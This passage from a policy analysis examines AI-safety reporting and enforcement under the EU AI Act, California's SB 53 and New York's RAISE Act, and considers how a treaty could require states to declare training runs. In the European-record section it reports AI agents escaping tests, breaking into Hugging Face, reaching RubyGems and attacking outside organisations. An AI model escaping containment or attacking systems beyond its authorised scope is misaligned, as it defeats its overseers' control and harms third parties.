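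*Article 101*, also in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the company intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, which would include failing to submit a notification, or supplied "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a formal request.

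Negligence is a useful middle standard for treaty drafters. A company that made an unavoidable mistake would escape a fine, but the Commission would not have to prove that anyone lied. Article 91 of the European Commission's text also requires each request for information to state what the company must provide, the deadline, and the fines for false answers. The company's authorised representatives must then answer on its behalf, which makes it hard to blame a junior employee.

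### Does the duty cover secret training?

The AI Act is less clear about a model that a company trains and never releases. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Another exemption covers models developed and used only for scientific research. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads Article 2(8) as excluding pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

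The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties to assess and reduce risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The two positions may be compatible for a model its developer intends to sell, since the early duties would prepare for its release, but they conflict over a model the developer never releases.

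Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, tells nobody and uses it only to study new training methods. The Commission could prove the size of the run and still fail to show that the company had to report it. Its case would be stronger if the company used the model to help run a service it sells in Europe, because the Commission's guidelines count some internal uses as placing a model on the market. To avoid this gap, a treaty meant to catch secret training would have to require states to declare the training runs themselves, or the chips.

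### The European record so far

The first disputes concern AI agents that escaped from tests, and none of the reported cases involves an undeclared training run. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model had attacked three outside organisations, and in September Google reported a similar incident involving three companies.

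The clearest omission concerns an earlier incident. Soares reports that Brussels acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. To establish this, officials had to show that the law required a report and that none had arrived, but not that OpenAI meant to hide the incident. However, an acknowledgement is not a formal finding, and the incident happened before the Commission gained the power to fine AI developers on 2 August.

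OpenAI reported the better-known incident, the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it had to, but that the reporting duty might not cover similar incidents in future.

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the EU's AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This matters legally because the fine for misleading information applies to answers to formal requests. Those answers also give the office definite statements to compare with the companies' records.

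On 6 December the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations might open that month or in January. Officials could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment, but some lawyers think the research exemption protects the companies. No formal case had opened about five months after the first disclosure, and a 90-day training run would have finished long before then.

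The law itself causes some of this delay. Before the Commission can fine a company, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel the fine. The AI Office is also small. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety. They have to monitor companies with thousands of employees.

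### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more weight on truthful statements. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but does not require a notice for each run. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, how they manage them or whether they follow the framework.

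Any developer covered by the law must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. These reports therefore cover some activity that outsiders would otherwise never see.

Before passing the bill, lawmakers exempted false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law). The European maximum for a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, far more than California's penalty unless the state proves many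 violations.

The law also protects some whistleblowers, but it leaves out many of the people most likely to notice undeclared chips. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. An electrician or a data-centre technician would usually not qualify, and the amendments removed contractors from the protection.

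Outsiders will have trouble checking the reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in January 2027, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more, but an engineer at another company can't contradict a report they haven't seen.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied, because the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy. In a dispute like this, the attorney general would have to prove what the framework meant as well as what OpenAI did. The "and" in Resolution 1441 raised much the same problem, although in this case the company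 wrote the text itself.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and gives them 72 hours to report incidents. False statements count as violations, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

### From companies to states

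These laws are more useful for drafting a treaty than for predicting whether it would deter violations. They show that a duty to report can be tied to a number of FLOP and can begin before training ends. They also show how quickly lawyers will look to a research exemption or an ambiguous phrase in a company's own document.

A regulator has powers over a company that no treaty body has over a state. The Commission can fine a developer or take its model off the European market, and a court can enforce the decision. A state controls its own police and courts, can jail a whistleblower and can expel inspectors, as Iran effectively did after the 2025 attacks. Enforcement is slow even against companies, so it would probably be harder against states. But foreign intelligence agencies put far more effort into watching rival governments than the AI Office can put into watching companies, so a state's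 undeclared training may be more likely to be discovered.

A state could also base its declaration on company reports. A government that already receives a notice for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP would have less excuse for leaving one out. But if the state conducted the training run itself, there would be no company to report it, and most company laws would not apply to a military laboratory.

No treaty in force requires governments to declare training runs or AI chips, and no negotiations over such a requirement had become public by early December 2026. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI asks its parties to report on how they carry it out, but not to list training runs. Soares reports that in September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, planned to bring leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology, but those talks would not be negotiations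 between governments.
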